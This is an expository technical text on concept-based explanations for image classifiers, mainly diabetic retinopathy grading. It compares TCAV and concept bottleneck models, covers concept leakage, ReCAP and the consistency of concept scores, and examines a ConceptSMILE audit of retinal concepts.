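A doctor could investigate such a mismatch by reviewing the mild cases that the classifier graded as moderate and checking whether it mistakes microaneurysms for small haemorrhages, which look similar. If it does, the developers know which kind of training image to add.

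However, the level 1 score can't explain the error on its own. A high score for HMA means that more HMA raises the logit for level 1, and this alone would make a level 1 prediction more likely. What decides between two levels is the difference between their logits. In the notation used earlier for TCAV, with $h_1$ and $h_2$ for the two levels, the relevant quantity is

$$v_C^l \cdot \big(\nabla h_2(a) - \nabla h_1(a)\big)$$

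If a step towards HMA raises the level 1 logit by 0.2 and the level 2 logit by 0.5, both derivatives are positive, but the prediction shifts towards level 2. Kim and colleagues don't discuss this difference. Their finding is consistent with the classifier's mistakes but doesn't show what caused them.

TCAV also gave the doctor no way to act on her wish, because it only measures the network.

### Concept bottleneck models and correcting a finding

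A concept bottleneck model lets a doctor change a finding and see a new grade. It splits the classifier into two mappings:

$$\hat{c} = f(x), \qquad \hat{y} = g(\hat{c})$$

The network $f$ turns the image $x$ into a list of concept values $\hat{c}$, one for each finding. The second mapping, $g$, computes the grade $\hat{y}$ from this list alone, so in principle all the evidence for the grade passes through the named findings.

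Developers can train both parts together by minimising

$$L_Y\big(g(f(x)),\, y\big) + \lambda\, L_C\big(f(x),\, c\big)$$

where $L_Y$ penalises wrong grades, $L_C$ penalises wrong findings, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. They can also train $f$ on the findings first and then fit $g$ to its outputs.

Suppose that only levels 1 and 2 are in question for a patient, and that $g$ computes their scores from the values for microaneurysms ($m$) and haemorrhages ($h$), where 1 means present and 0 absent:

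$$z_1 = 2m - 2h, \qquad z_2 = m + 2h$$

The network detects the microaneurysms but misses a haemorrhage, so $m = 1$ and $h = 0$. The scores are 2 for level 1 and 1 for level 2, which gives level 1 a probability of 73%. The doctor notices the haemorrhage and changes its entry from "absent" to "present". With $h = 1$, the scores become 0 and 3, and the model now predicts level 2 with a probability of 95%. This agrees with the scale, since the eye has more than just microaneurysms.

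Real models usually pass on intermediate values instead of ones and zeros. In this example, the grade changes when $h$ exceeds 0.25. If the network returns $h = 0.3$ and the screen rounds it to "absent", the doctor sees "microaneurysms only" next to "level 2", a combination that the scale rules out.

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* that explanations built into a model follow its decision process more closely than explanations added afterwards. That holds for $g$ when it is a simple formula, because anyone can check the arithmetic. But the network $f$ is as opaque as any other, so the doctor still can't tell why it returned "haemorrhage".

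### Storås and Sundgaard's comparison

Storås and Sundgaard (2024) compared TCAV and bottleneck models on seven public datasets. Four had severity grades, covering 42,374 images in total, of which 68% were level 0 and only 3% were level 4. Four had expert outlines of individual findings. FGADR was the only dataset with both, and the only one with outlines of IRMA and neovascularisation.

| Finding | Images with the finding, all four outlined datasets | FGADR alone |
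|---|---|---|
| Microaneurysms | 2,155 | 1,424 |
| Haemorrhages | 2,191 | 1,456 |
| Hard exudates | 1,894 | 1,279 |
| Soft exudates | 942 | 627 |
| IRMA | 159 | 159 |
| Neovascularisation | 49 | 49 |

For TCAV, they trained an ordinary DenseNet-121 network on the graded images, keeping each patient's images in the same split. For each finding, they built a vector from 45 images that showed it and 45 that didn't, repeated this with 20 different negative sets, and kept only statistically significant results. They also balanced the other findings between the two groups, so that a vector for "hard exudates" would be less likely to encode haemorrhages as well.

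The bottleneck models needed images labelled for every finding. Storås and Sundgaard trained one model on all six findings, using FGADR, and another on the four common findings, which let them add the other three outlined datasets. In both models, $g$ was a logistic regression, a weighted sum like the one in the worked example.

The table shows how well the models graded diabetic retinopathy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for the five levels, so rare levels count as much as common ones.

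| Model | All graded datasets: accuracy | Balanced | FGADR only: accuracy | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, explained with TCAV | 81.2% | 62.3% | 66.7% | 55.2% |
| Bottleneck, four findings | 71.9% | 44.8% | 52.9% | 51.7% |
| Bottleneck, six findings | 24.8% | 39.9% | 55.0% | 56.0% |

The four-finding model's 71.9% accuracy on the combined test images is a poor result, because always predicting "level 0" would be about 68% accurate. The six-finding model did far worse outside the dataset it was trained on. On FGADR, it had the best balanced accuracy by less than one percentage point, but the ordinary network's plain accuracy was almost 12 points higher.

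The ordinary network learned grades from more than 33,800 images, while the whole FGADR dataset has 1,842, so these figures don't isolate the effect of a bottleneck on performance. With equal data, the gap might be much smaller.

### Which findings the two methods reported

Storås and Sundgaard computed TCAV scores on 50 test images per level and compared the results with the scale.

| Level | Findings with the highest TCAV scores | Findings the six-concept bottleneck model detected |
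|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microaneurysms | Mainly microaneurysms |
| 2 | IRMA, soft exudates, microaneurysms | All except neovascularisation |
| 3 | Microaneurysms, haemorrhages, both kinds of exudate, IRMA | All except neovascularisation |
| 4 | Neovascularisation, then hard exudates and haemorrhages | Neovascularisation among others |

The TCAV result column measures how the grade responds to a finding, while the bottleneck model's column counts the findings that the model reported as present.

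IRMA was unexpected at level 2 because doctors mainly associate it with level 3. The researchers checked the data and found that several level 2 images did contain IRMA, and that the network had graded several level 3 images as level 2. On the grading scale, IRMA indicates level 3 only when it is *prominent*, so an eye with slight IRMA can belong to level 2. Part of the apparent mismatch therefore arises because the concept records whether IRMA is present but not how much there is.

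Storås and Sundgaard find the overall agreement with medical knowledge encouraging. That agreement is evidence of plausibility, but they didn't test faithfulness, for example by removing the findings from the images. They took the TCAV activations from the last block before the prediction layer, where, as in the concrete example, activations mostly reflect the decision. The results for neovascularisation are also based on very little data. The 45 positive examples were nearly all the images available, and a tenth of FGADR would contain about five such images.

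### What the corrections achieved

The six-finding model got 86.2% of the individual findings right on FGADR. If its errors were independent, it would get all six right for about 41% of images, so a doctor would often have something to correct.

Storås and Sundgaard simulated a doctor who knows the true findings and corrects only those the network got wrong. The logistic regression had learned from graded values rather than 1s and 0s, so they marked a finding as present with a value higher than 99% of the network's outputs on the training images, and as absent with a value lower than 99% of them.

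| Six-finding model on FGADR | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No corrections | 55.0% | 56.0% |
| Wrong findings corrected on all images | 54.0% | 59.0% |
| Wrong findings corrected only on misgraded images | 64.6% | 69.4% |

In one level 4 image, the model had missed the neovascularisation and predicted level 3. Correcting that one finding produced the right grade.

The researchers call such corrections a great advantage of bottleneck models, but the large gain in the last row depends on knowing in advance which images the model graded wrongly, and a clinician doesn't know this. The middle row is closer to what she could expect. There, the corrections raised balanced accuracy by three points but lowered accuracy by one.

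The rows also show that correcting findings can make a correct grade wrong. Corrections on misgraded images added 9.6 points of accuracy, but corrections on all images led to a net loss of one point, so about a tenth of all test images must have gone from a right grade to a wrong one after correction. This is a rough estimate, because the best result took five corrected findings for all images and six for the misgraded ones. Later research studies harmful corrections specifically, for instance *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026).

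Storås and Sundgaard conclude that TCAV offers the better trade-off between performance and explainability until larger datasets with both grades and findings exist. They recommend choosing a method based on the available data and the user's preferences. A bottleneck model suits users who want to correct findings and have the labels to train one. Storås and Sundgaard name feedback from ophthalmologists as the next step.

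This advice is sound for a developer who wants to know what a grading network has learned. The bottleneck model is more useful to a clinician with one patient, because it at least lists findings for that patient's eye.

### What six yes-or-no findings leave out

The dataset counts probably explain the disappointing effect of the corrections. FGADR has 287 level 4 images but only 49 images with outlined neovascularisation, so at least 238 of the level 4 images (83%) have none outlined. If the graders followed the scale, most of these eyes had bleeding in front of the retina or into the gel, and neither is among the six concepts. The annotators may also have missed some new vessels.

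Level 3 has the same problem. FGADR has 647 level 3 images, and at most 159 of them can show IRMA. The other 488 or more must have qualified by beaded veins, which are not among the concepts, or by more than 20 haemorrhages in each quadrant, which the concept "haemorrhage: present" cannot distinguish from a single haemorrhage. Even if a doctor corrected every finding, $g$ would lack the information that separates level 2 from level 3.

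Any ophthalmologist would recognise the names in this model, but the names do not meet the requirement because they are less detailed than the grading scale.

*Deep Learning Interpretability*, a chapter about clinical concepts in neural networks, makes the same criticism of concept activation vectors. Clinicians often work with measurements such as the size of a lesion, so the chapter extends the method to continuous quantities with regression concept vectors. For haemorrhages, a regression concept vector would give the direction in which their number increases, rather than separate images that have them from images that don't. The chapter applies this mainly to a different eye disease, in premature babies.

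A more recent grader, *PARAGraph* (2026), records the type, relative area and anatomical position of every lesion and links these records in a graph. This is much closer to what a level 3 decision requires, provided the program that outlines the lesions is accurate.

### When a concept value carries more than its name

A bottleneck model can make up for missing detail in a way the doctor doesn't see. Suppose the network returns 0.7 for "haemorrhage" when there are a few and 0.95 when there are many. The screen shows "present" in both cases, but the logistic regression uses the difference to separate level 2 from level 3. Researchers call this concept leakage because the concept value carries extra information about the label.

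*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines the main form, task leakage, with mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity tells you about another:

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

Here $C_i$ is the true value of concept $i$, $\hat{C}_i$ the model's value, and $Y$ the label. In a set with equal numbers of level 2 and level 3 images, all with haemorrhages, the true value for haemorrhages is always "present", so it gives 0 bits of information about the level. If the model's value is always 0.7 at level 2 and 0.95 at level 3, it gives 1 bit, enough to identify the level every time. In a second form of leakage, inter-concept leakage, the model's value for one concept carries extra information about another concept.

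Leakage can improve accuracy, but it makes the explanation incomplete and corrections unpredictable. For example, if the network misses a single small haemorrhage and the doctor changes "absent" to "present", the software might enter a value near the top of the range, as in Storås and Sundgaard's simulation. That value is typical of an eye full of haemorrhages, so $g$ may jump to level 3.

Storås and Sundgaard didn't measure leakage, so we don't know whether it happened in their model. It could have, because the concept network started from the weights of a network trained to predict grades, and the logistic regression learned from graded values.

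The obvious remedy is to pass on only "present" or "absent". *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes such hard bottlenecks as an improvised way to limit the information that gets through. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* instead claims that hard values leak more than graded ones. This is hard to accept as a general rule, since a yes-or-no value can carry at most one bit, and rounding a graded value can only remove information. A hard bottleneck also removes useful detail, such as the number of haemorrhages, unless the developers add it as a separate concept.

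A low leakage score is not enough to show that an explanation is good either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports task leakage for four designs, from one training run each. A standard bottleneck model scored 0.052 and a probabilistic version 0.108. An energy-based design scored only 0.002, meaning its concept values carried almost no extra information, but it predicts the label from the image instead of from those values.

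Some recent retinopathy graders include a similar route around the findings on purpose. *HierarchiRetina* (2026) combines image features with outlines of lesions roughly as follows:

$$F = F_{\text{image}} + \gamma\, F_{\text{lesions}}$$

The second term also draws on the image, and the network learns the number $\gamma$, which starts at zero. The grader therefore begins training as a plain image classifier, and the lesion outlines affect the grade only if training moves $\gamma$ away from zero. This protects the grade from bad outlines, but a clinician could see neatly outlined lesions that had almost no influence on it. The developers should at least publish the final $\gamma$ and how much the grades change when they blank out the outlines. PARAGraph has a separate image branch for the same reason, and the same caution applies to it.

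Clinical wording can also come from a separate model. In *From Pixels to Explanations* (2026), a language model receives the photograph and the classifier's predicted grade and probabilities, then writes two to four sentences in clinical terms. Its instructions forbid inventing lesions and require it to label generic statements as generic. These are good precautions, but the text still describes the language model's interpretation of the image, given the grade. If the text mentions haemorrhages, the classifier may or may not have used them to predict that grade.

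A direct way to check a concept's name is to cover the finding it refers to and see whether the concept's value falls. The survey on concept-based models cites a study in which bottleneck models kept reporting concepts after researchers had completely masked the relevant regions. If "haemorrhage" stays at 0.9 after every haemorrhage in a fundus image is covered, the network is inferring it from something else, perhaps nearby exudates.

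### Right diagnoses with wrong findings

Even without leakage, a model can reach the right diagnosis from findings that aren't in the eye. In *ReCAP* (November 2026), Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues measured how often this happens. With the strongest earlier method they tested, an average of 27.1% of correct diagnoses across five kinds of medical image relied on at least one wrong concept. With their own method, the share was 9.6%.

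ReCAP checks one finding at a time and stops when the diagnosis is clear enough. For each finding, the concept network outputs "present" or "absent", or no result if its uncertainty is above a threshold. The researchers estimate this uncertainty by running the network repeatedly with random parts switched off.

To choose the next finding, the method looks for the one whose answer should best separate patients with different diagnoses. It measures the remaining doubt about the diagnosis with the Gibbs error,

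$$G = 1 - \sum_y p(y)^2$$

where $p(y)$ is the current probability of diagnosis $y$. This is the chance that two diagnoses drawn at random from these probabilities would differ. For every finding not yet requested, ReCAP then computes

$$\sum_a p(a)^3\, G_a$$

and picks the finding with the lowest result. Here $p(a)$ is the predicted probability of answer $a$, and $G_a$ is the doubt that would remain after it.

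Suppose half the patients have retinopathy. The network would report microaneurysms in half of all patients, and the probability of disease would be 95% when it reports them and 5% when it does not. The remaining doubt is 0.095 in both groups, and the sum is 0.024. The network would report soft exudates in only a tenth of patients, all of them ill. No doubt remains for that tenth, but the doubt for the other nine tenths is still 0.49, and the sum is 0.36. ReCAP therefore checks for microaneurysms first.

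Finally, it rechecks the answers and drops any finding whose removal leaves the diagnosis the same and its probabilities almost unchanged.

The retinal test used 1,500 fundus images from the DDR dataset, with four findings and two possible diagnoses, retinopathy or no retinopathy. The table below includes Joint-AFA, an earlier method that learns by trial and error which findings to request.

| Method | Explanations with no wrong finding | Accuracy | Findings per explanation |
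|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck model | 56.4% | 82.9% | 4.0 |
| Joint-AFA | 77.2% | 82.9% | 1.5 |
| ReCAP | 83.2% | 83.5% | 1.7 |

The improvement over an ordinary bottleneck model is large, and accuracy didn't suffer. Much of the improvement comes from reporting fewer findings. The concept network was wrong about 18.3% of findings overall, but only about 11.0% of the 70% that passed the uncertainty threshold. Four findings at the higher rate give an average of 0.73 errors per explanation, while 1.7 findings at the lower rate give 0.19, which is already close to ReCAP's result. ReCAP's choice of which findings to request may therefore have contributed little to reliability on fundus images. The evidence that this choice helps is stronger on blood cells, where ReCAP stayed ahead of three other methods when all had requested the same number of findings.

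ReCAP's selection rule is mathematically guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible separation between diagnoses for a fixed number of requests, provided the probabilities are exact. This guarantee holds whether or not the concept network's answers are correct, so it doesn't ensure that a reported haemorrhage exists. A separate result limits the expected number of wrong findings, but it assumes that the network's error rate stays below a known limit whatever its previous answers were. Nahiduzzaman and colleagues acknowledge that an average error rate doesn't establish this.

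The retinal test is easier than clinical grading for two reasons. Any one of the four findings is enough to tell retinopathy from a healthy eye, so a short explanation can be sufficient, whereas choosing among five levels requires ruling findings out and counting them. The method's theory also assumes that the true findings contain everything in the image that matters for the diagnosis, and the six findings in FGADR clearly don't for levels 3 and 4.

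A short list could also mislead a clinician about the findings it omits. If the explanation reads only "microaneurysms: present", she may assume that the eye has no haemorrhages, when ReCAP may simply not have queried them, obtained no answer or dropped the answer as unnecessary. The display should mark those cases differently. No clinicians took part in the study, and the researchers list validation with clinicians as a next step.

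### Who labels the findings

All of these bottleneck models depend on experts who mark findings image by image. Outlining every microaneurysm takes far longer than giving a photograph a single grade, which is why Storås and Sundgaard had tens of thousands of graded images but fewer than 2,000 that were both graded and annotated for all six findings. Neovascularisation, the finding with the most serious consequences, had the fewest examples.

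TCAV needs much less, since the 45 positive examples per finding can come from outside the training data. Storås and Sundgaard tried cropping these examples to the area around the findings, and the results hardly changed. They suggest that whole images may be good enough, which would save the work of outlining. But they admit that the test was weak, because each crop had to be at least 520 pixels wide and high, so cropping removed almost nothing from smaller photographs.

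*CBVLM* (2025) requires no training because it uses a general vision-language model. In the retinopathy test, the model receives a few solved examples and a list of concepts, then selects the matching grade from five options. This could spare a hospital most of the labelling needed for training, but the hospital would still need expert labels to test how often the reported findings are wrong.

### Valid signs that the scale doesn't list

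An explanation can disagree with the scale without the classifier being wrong. Laser scars, one of the findings Kim and colleagues tested, are not in the definitions of the five levels. They are still good evidence of advanced disease, because doctors use the laser treatment that causes them mainly for proliferative retinopathy. An explanation that gives them a high score for level 4 makes medical sense, even though it departs from the scale.

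Whether the classifier should use treatment scars depends on the patients. In a clinic that follows people after treatment, a scar is informative. In a screening programme for people who have never been treated, there are no scars, and a classifier that relies on them could miss new vessels. *Deep Learning Interpretability* describes a similar case outside imaging, in which a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. The pattern was real, but it existed because hospitals treated those patients more urgently, so using it to decide who needs urgent care would have been dangerous.

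An ophthalmologist who finds an unlisted sign in an explanation should therefore ask how the sign became associated with the grade and whether that association holds for her own patients. For laser scars, she can check by measuring the classifier's accuracy on level 4 eyes that have never had laser treatment.

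## Giving the same explanation for the same evidence

ACE and SPACE, two different explanation methods, gave opposite scores to cracks in concrete. A single method can also give conflicting results. If it ranks "pinhole" first among the concepts one day and fourth the next, and nobody has changed the network, then the method caused the difference, and an engineer can't act on either ranking.

### Five kinds of consistency

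Researchers use the word "consistency" for at least five things, and a method can do well on one of them and badly on another.

| Consistency between | What changes | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Only the method's random choices, such as the starting points for clustering | A second run splits "crack" into two concepts |
| Choices of example images | The pictures that define the concept | "Pinhole" scores high with one factory's pictures and low with another's |
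| Network layers | The layer whose activations the method uses | "Rust" counts for a class at one layer and against it at the next |
| Images assigned to one concept | The image, within one concept's group | The "pinhole" group also contains drilled bolt holes |
| Harmless changes to an image | Something that has no bearing on the defect or diagnosis, such as a date stamp | The stamp moves the mask away from the lesion |

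Explanations may differ between retrained models because the models themselves differ. Training starts from random numbers, so two networks can learn different cues from the same photographs and reach the same accuracy. A faithful method should then give a different explanation for each network.

An engineer can separate real differences from noise by running the method several times on each network. If "edge" scores between 0.60 and 0.62 on one network and between 0.20 and 0.22 on the other, the networks probably differ. If the scores range from 0.2 to 0.6 on both, the engineer can't tell whether they differ.

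### Measuring agreement between two runs

Extraction methods number their concepts arbitrarily, so concept 3 in one run may be concept 7 in the next. The engineer therefore has to match the concepts before comparing them. One way is to apply both runs to the same images and compute the intersection over union of every pair of masks, the same measure used to compare a mask with an expert's outline. If one mask has 400 pixels, the other has 500, and they share 300, together they cover 400 + 500 − 300 = 600 pixels, so their intersection over union is 300/600, or 0.5.

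Taking the best pair first can spoil the rest of the matching. Here are the overlaps between two concepts from each run:

| | Run 2, concept X | Run 2, concept Y |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1, concept A | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Run 1, concept B | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Pairing A with X leaves B with Y, for a total of 0.7. Pairing A with Y and B with X gives 1.0, so this is the better match. Standard assignment algorithms find the best total for any number of concepts. The engineer should report concepts that still have almost no overlap with their partners as unmatched, since a concept that appears in only one run is itself an inconsistency.

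An overlap of 0.5 is very good for small masks, such as those of a pinhole, but worse than chance for large ones, such as those of a background. Two randomly placed masks that each cover 80% of an image share 64% of it on average and together cover 96%, which gives an overlap of about 0.67. If each mask covers only 1%, the overlap expected by chance is about 0.005.

The next step is to compare the importance ranks of the matched concepts. Spearman's rank correlation does this with

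$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of concepts and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of concept $i$. If five concepts rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in one run and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 in the other, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 0.8. This number treats a swap at the top of the list like a swap at the bottom, although only the first is likely to change what the engineer does. It also exaggerates tiny differences between scores, so it is worth looking at the scores as well.

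### Why TCAV scores can keep varying

The concepts in TCAV have names, so they need no matching, but its runs differ because each one uses new random counterexamples. Wenkmann and Garreau worked out how quickly this variation shrinks as the number of random images, $N$, grows while the concept images stay fixed. This case is realistic because a concept in Broden, a widely used collection of labelled images, has about 50 examples on average, while random photographs are easy to collect.

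Under mild assumptions, the variance of the concept vector provably falls roughly as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random images. Using four times as many random images should therefore halve the typical deviation. Experiments on images, tables, text and combinations of these agree with the theory.

A stable vector does not guarantee a stable TCAV score, as Schnoor and colleagues caution. The score is the fraction of images whose derivative along the vector is positive. For some images, the derivative may be zero along the direction that the vector approaches, so even a tiny remaining error in the vector determines the sign. For example, 60 of 100 photographs might have a clearly positive derivative along this direction, while the other 40 have a derivative of zero and share the same gradient. In each run, all 40 get the same sign, so the score is either 0.6 or 1.0, however many random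 images the engineer adds.

Averaging over several runs does help, because the variance of the average falls in proportion to the number of runs. Let the variance of a single score be $a/N + b$, where $b$ is the part that more images can't remove. If the engineer divides $R$ random images equally among $s$ runs, each run gets $R/s$ of them, and the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{1}{s}\left(\frac{a}{R/s} + b\right) = \frac{a}{R} + \frac{b}{s}$$

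Only the second term depends on the number of runs. With 1,000 images and the invented values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.01$, the typical deviation is about 0.10 for one large run and about 0.045 for the average of ten runs with 100 images each. Several runs of moderate size are therefore better than a single large one, as long as each has enough images for the formula to hold.

### Dependence on the example images

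Averaging over random counterexamples can't correct a poor choice of concept images. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, measured how much that choice matters. They used three methods to explain one network, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of places, with concept labels from two public datasets, ADE20k and Pascal.

The simplest method predicts the network's output from the objects people have labelled in each image. It explained "hockey arena" by grandstands, goals, ice rinks and scoreboards when the images came from ADE20k, but by playthings and roads when they came from Pascal.

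NetDissect names individual neurons after the concepts they respond to. It gave 60 of 123 neurons very different names depending on whether it used the ADE20k or Pascal dataset. For example, it named one neuron "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

For TCAV, the researchers used each dataset to compute vectors for the same 32 concepts, then compared each concept's vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average similarity was about 0.08. Even "ceiling", an easily recognized concept, reached only 0.27.

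These vectors recognised their concepts fairly well. They scored an image containing the concept above one without it about 92% of the time on ADE20k and 88% on Pascal. But many different directions can separate the same two groups of images, and the one that training produces depends on what else is in the images. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences in the datasets' content led to different vectors. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images.

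Choosing example images that resemble the network's training data is generally good advice, but at Deevio such images would have associated pinholes with one mould. A safer approach is to build the concept vector twice, once from the factory's own images and once from another source. If the two vectors give different scores, the engineer should look for a feature that accompanies the concept in only one of the two sets.

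### What else a concept vector encodes

Nicolson and colleagues studied such accompanying features on Elements, a set of computer-generated pictures of shapes in which they controlled every colour, texture and position. They trained networks on three versions of Elements. When colours and shapes were independent, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive similarity. When only triangles could be red, the vectors were slightly similar. When red and triangles always occurred together, the vectors were almost the same. They call such concepts entangled.

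Entanglement also affected the scores. For the class "striped triangles", "red" had a high TCAV score in the network trained on the dataset version in which only triangles could be red. This network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle, so the researchers consider it unlikely that it used the colour. The accuracy suggests that the network didn't need red, but red could still have raised the logit when present, since every red shape in that dataset was a triangle.

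A vector can also encode where the concept was in the example images. The engineer can check this by grouping the vector's numbers by the position they came from, which gives 49 groups for a 7 × 7 map. The length (norm) of each group shows how much that position matters. If the pinhole is near the rim of the casting in every example, the groups for the rim will have the largest norms, and the vector will represent "pinhole near the rim".

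Concept vectors that depend on position are sometimes useful. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on the class "striped triangles on the left" and built separate vectors for stripes on the left and on the right. The left-hand vector had a high score, while the right-hand vector's score often didn't differ significantly from those of random vectors. This showed that the network had learned to use position.

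### Dependence on the layer

TCAV measures sensitivity at one layer, and users mostly want to know about the whole network. To compare layers, Nicolson and colleagues define two concept vectors as consistent if a step along either has the same effect further on. Let $f$ be the part of the network between the two layers, $a$ the activations at the earlier layer, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ the two vectors. They are consistent if

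$$f(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2$$

for every image. The step $v_1$ must therefore cause exactly the same shift whatever the image shows. The researchers prove that this requires $f$ to be a linear function, possibly with a repeating pattern added whose period is exactly $v_1$. Nothing in ordinary training would produce such a pattern, so concept vectors from different layers will almost never be fully consistent.

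Explanations from different layers of the same network can lead to opposite conclusions. In a network trained on Elements, "cross" counted towards one class at the third layer and against it at the fourth, although linear classifiers recognised the shape with over 93% accuracy at every layer.

To find out how common this is, Nicolson and colleagues computed a layer consistency score from the significant TCAV results for each concept and class:

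$$S = |2(q - 0.5)|$$

Here $q$ is the share of layers at which the concept scores above the average of random vectors. $S$ is 1 if all layers agree on the direction, 0.5 if three out of four agree, and 0 if they split evenly.

| | Elements | ImageNet (everyday photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Average layer consistency | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Scores of 0.5 or less | 23% | 14% |
| Scores of 0 | 5.5% | 2.1% |

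Scores from different layers usually agree, but someone who tests only one layer has a fair chance of picking one whose score conflicts with the others. The researchers speculate that each layer encodes a different part of the concept, in which case two opposite scores could both be correct. They recommend testing several layers.

*GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) instead aligns the vectors from different layers and merges them into one. The paper reports that this significantly reduces the variation in TCAV scores. With a merged vector, the user doesn't have to choose a layer, but merging can hide a real difference between layers, so it makes sense to publish the separate scores too. ECLAD's stacked descriptors also avoid the choice of a single layer, but they still depend on which layers are stacked.

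### Melanoma scores that agreed but meant little

Nicolson and colleagues also applied their advice to a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs. They built vectors for clinical concepts such as regular and irregular streaks, using 70 images per concept. They also tested dark corners, dark borders and rulers in the photographs, which are unrelated to the disease.

The first concept vectors used random images as counterexamples and recognised the clinical concepts with an accuracy of only 50–65%, when guessing would give 50%. Using images that experts had labelled as lacking the concept raised accuracy to 60–75%, but vectors with opposite meanings were then often the most similar to each other. The vector for regular vascular structures resembled only the one for irregular vascular structures, probably because the two shared their counterexamples. If a vector doesn't separate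 regular from irregular structures, labelling it as either one is misleading.

Nicolson and colleagues conclude that neither set of clinical vectors can produce meaningful TCAV scores, even though the scores looked convincing. With both sets of counterexamples, the scores for many clinical concepts agreed across layers. The irregular features scored high for malignant images, as a dermatologist would expect. A reviewer who checked only whether the scores were stable and plausible would have approved them.

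The vectors for rulers and dark borders were much more accurate, at 80–90%, but less consistent. "Ruler" counted towards malignancy at one layer and against it at another, although the two vectors' accuracies differed by less than one percentage point. The researchers draw no conclusion about rulers, which is more useful than a reassuring score from a mislabelled vector.

### ConceptSMILE's audit of retinal concepts

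*ConceptSMILE*, a July 2026 paper, tests how changing an image affects concepts. It uses 40 photographs of the retina, ten each from the public datasets HRF, APTOS, ODIR and IDRiD, and three concepts: lesion, blood vessels and optic disc (the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye).

MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, supplied the concepts. Qwen2.5-VL received the photograph and a fixed prompt asking it to report on the three concepts.

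The audit has four steps.

1. Divide the photograph into about seven regions and make 50 altered copies, each with a different combination of regions blacked out.
2. Run the concept system on every copy and record how far its response for each concept moves from the original response.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks as the copy becomes less like the original. With $d$ as the distance between the two images, measured on the output of a separate network, and $\sigma$ as a constant, the weight is $w = e^{-d^2/\sigma^2}$.
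4. Train a surrogate, a simpler model made of decision trees, to predict the movement of the response from the list of blacked-out regions. The surrogate then shows which regions each concept depends on.

The audit's fidelity is how well the surrogate reproduces the concept system's responses. The usual measure is $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average. The surrogate scored 0.8503 for MedSAM and 0.5070 for the vision-language model. MedSAM's responses are thus easier to predict from the covered regions, which is plausible for a program that outlines shapes, but its concepts may still be wrong.

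The experiment didn't include a disease classifier, so its results can't show whether any retinopathy classifier relies on lesions. The paper's stated aim was to audit existing concept systems, and MedSAM and the vision-language model each found concepts directly in the photograph without using them for diagnosis. The paper calls a concept faithful if its response changes more when the relevant regions are blacked out. By that measure, the vision-language model did best on vessels, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.71 across the four datasets, all statistically significant. For MedSAM, only three of the twelve combinations of concept and dataset were significant in the same analysis.

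To test stability, the researchers added a date or the logo of Britain's National Health Service to the photograph and measured how much the explanations before and after the change overlapped. The table gives the range of overlap across the four datasets, where 1 means the explanations are identical.

| Concept | MedSAM, date | MedSAM, logo | Vision-language model, date | Vision-language model, logo |
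|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | 0.43–0.60 | 0.25–0.51 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.67–1.00 |
| Blood vessels | 0.66–0.72 | 0.25–0.43 | 0.60–1.00 | 0.43–1.00 |
| Optic disc | 0.96–0.98 | 0.45–0.99 | 0.43–0.67 | 0.43–0.67 |

Neither system was stable for every concept. When a date appeared in the image, the region MedSAM marked as the optic disc hardly moved, but its lesion regions did. The vision-language model's lesion regions hardly moved, but its optic disc region did. Overlaps between small sets of regions are also hard to interpret. Even two random selections of five regions from the same seven share at least three, so their overlap (intersection over union) can't fall below 0.43.

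Repeated runs on an unchanged photograph agreed closely, with standard deviations below 0.02 for every concept. Changes in image quality had a larger effect. The researchers varied the contrast of one HRF photograph and covered up to 3% of its width to imitate a blink. The surrogate's predictions for vessels and lesions mostly stayed accurate, but those for the optic disc were sometimes worse than always predicting the average.

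The lesion results for MedSAM on APTOS show how an explanation can be consistent but wrong. Of the three concepts, lesions had the lowest variance between runs, with an $R^2$ of 0.89. But the explanations ranked a clinically relevant region above an irrelevant one only 26% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Either the method reliably highlighted the wrong regions, or the sign of its scores was reversed. The rate was below 50% for MedSAM's lesions on all four datasets.

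The paper also reports this comparison for the vision-language model, but those figures need checking. For HRF and APTOS, nearly all the accuracy values match $R^2$ values in another of the paper's tables to four decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

The study used 40 images and three broad concepts and involved no clinicians, so it only demonstrates a method, as its developers acknowledge. They didn't test microaneurysms or haemorrhages separately, and a camera would not produce a black patch on a retina. They also had to leave out Gemini, Google's commercial model, because thousands of altered retinal images appeared to trigger the provider's usage restrictions. A hospital that buys access to a commercial model could face similar restrictions when auditing it.

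### When an explanation should change

A date stamp or hospital logo on an image may well affect a classifier's diagnosis, even though it has no bearing on the patient's condition. If a classifier has learned to associate a particular hospital's logo with severe disease, adding the logo changes the evidence it uses. A faithful explanation should then change too. An explanation that kept showing the same lesions would hide the classifier's reliance on the logo.

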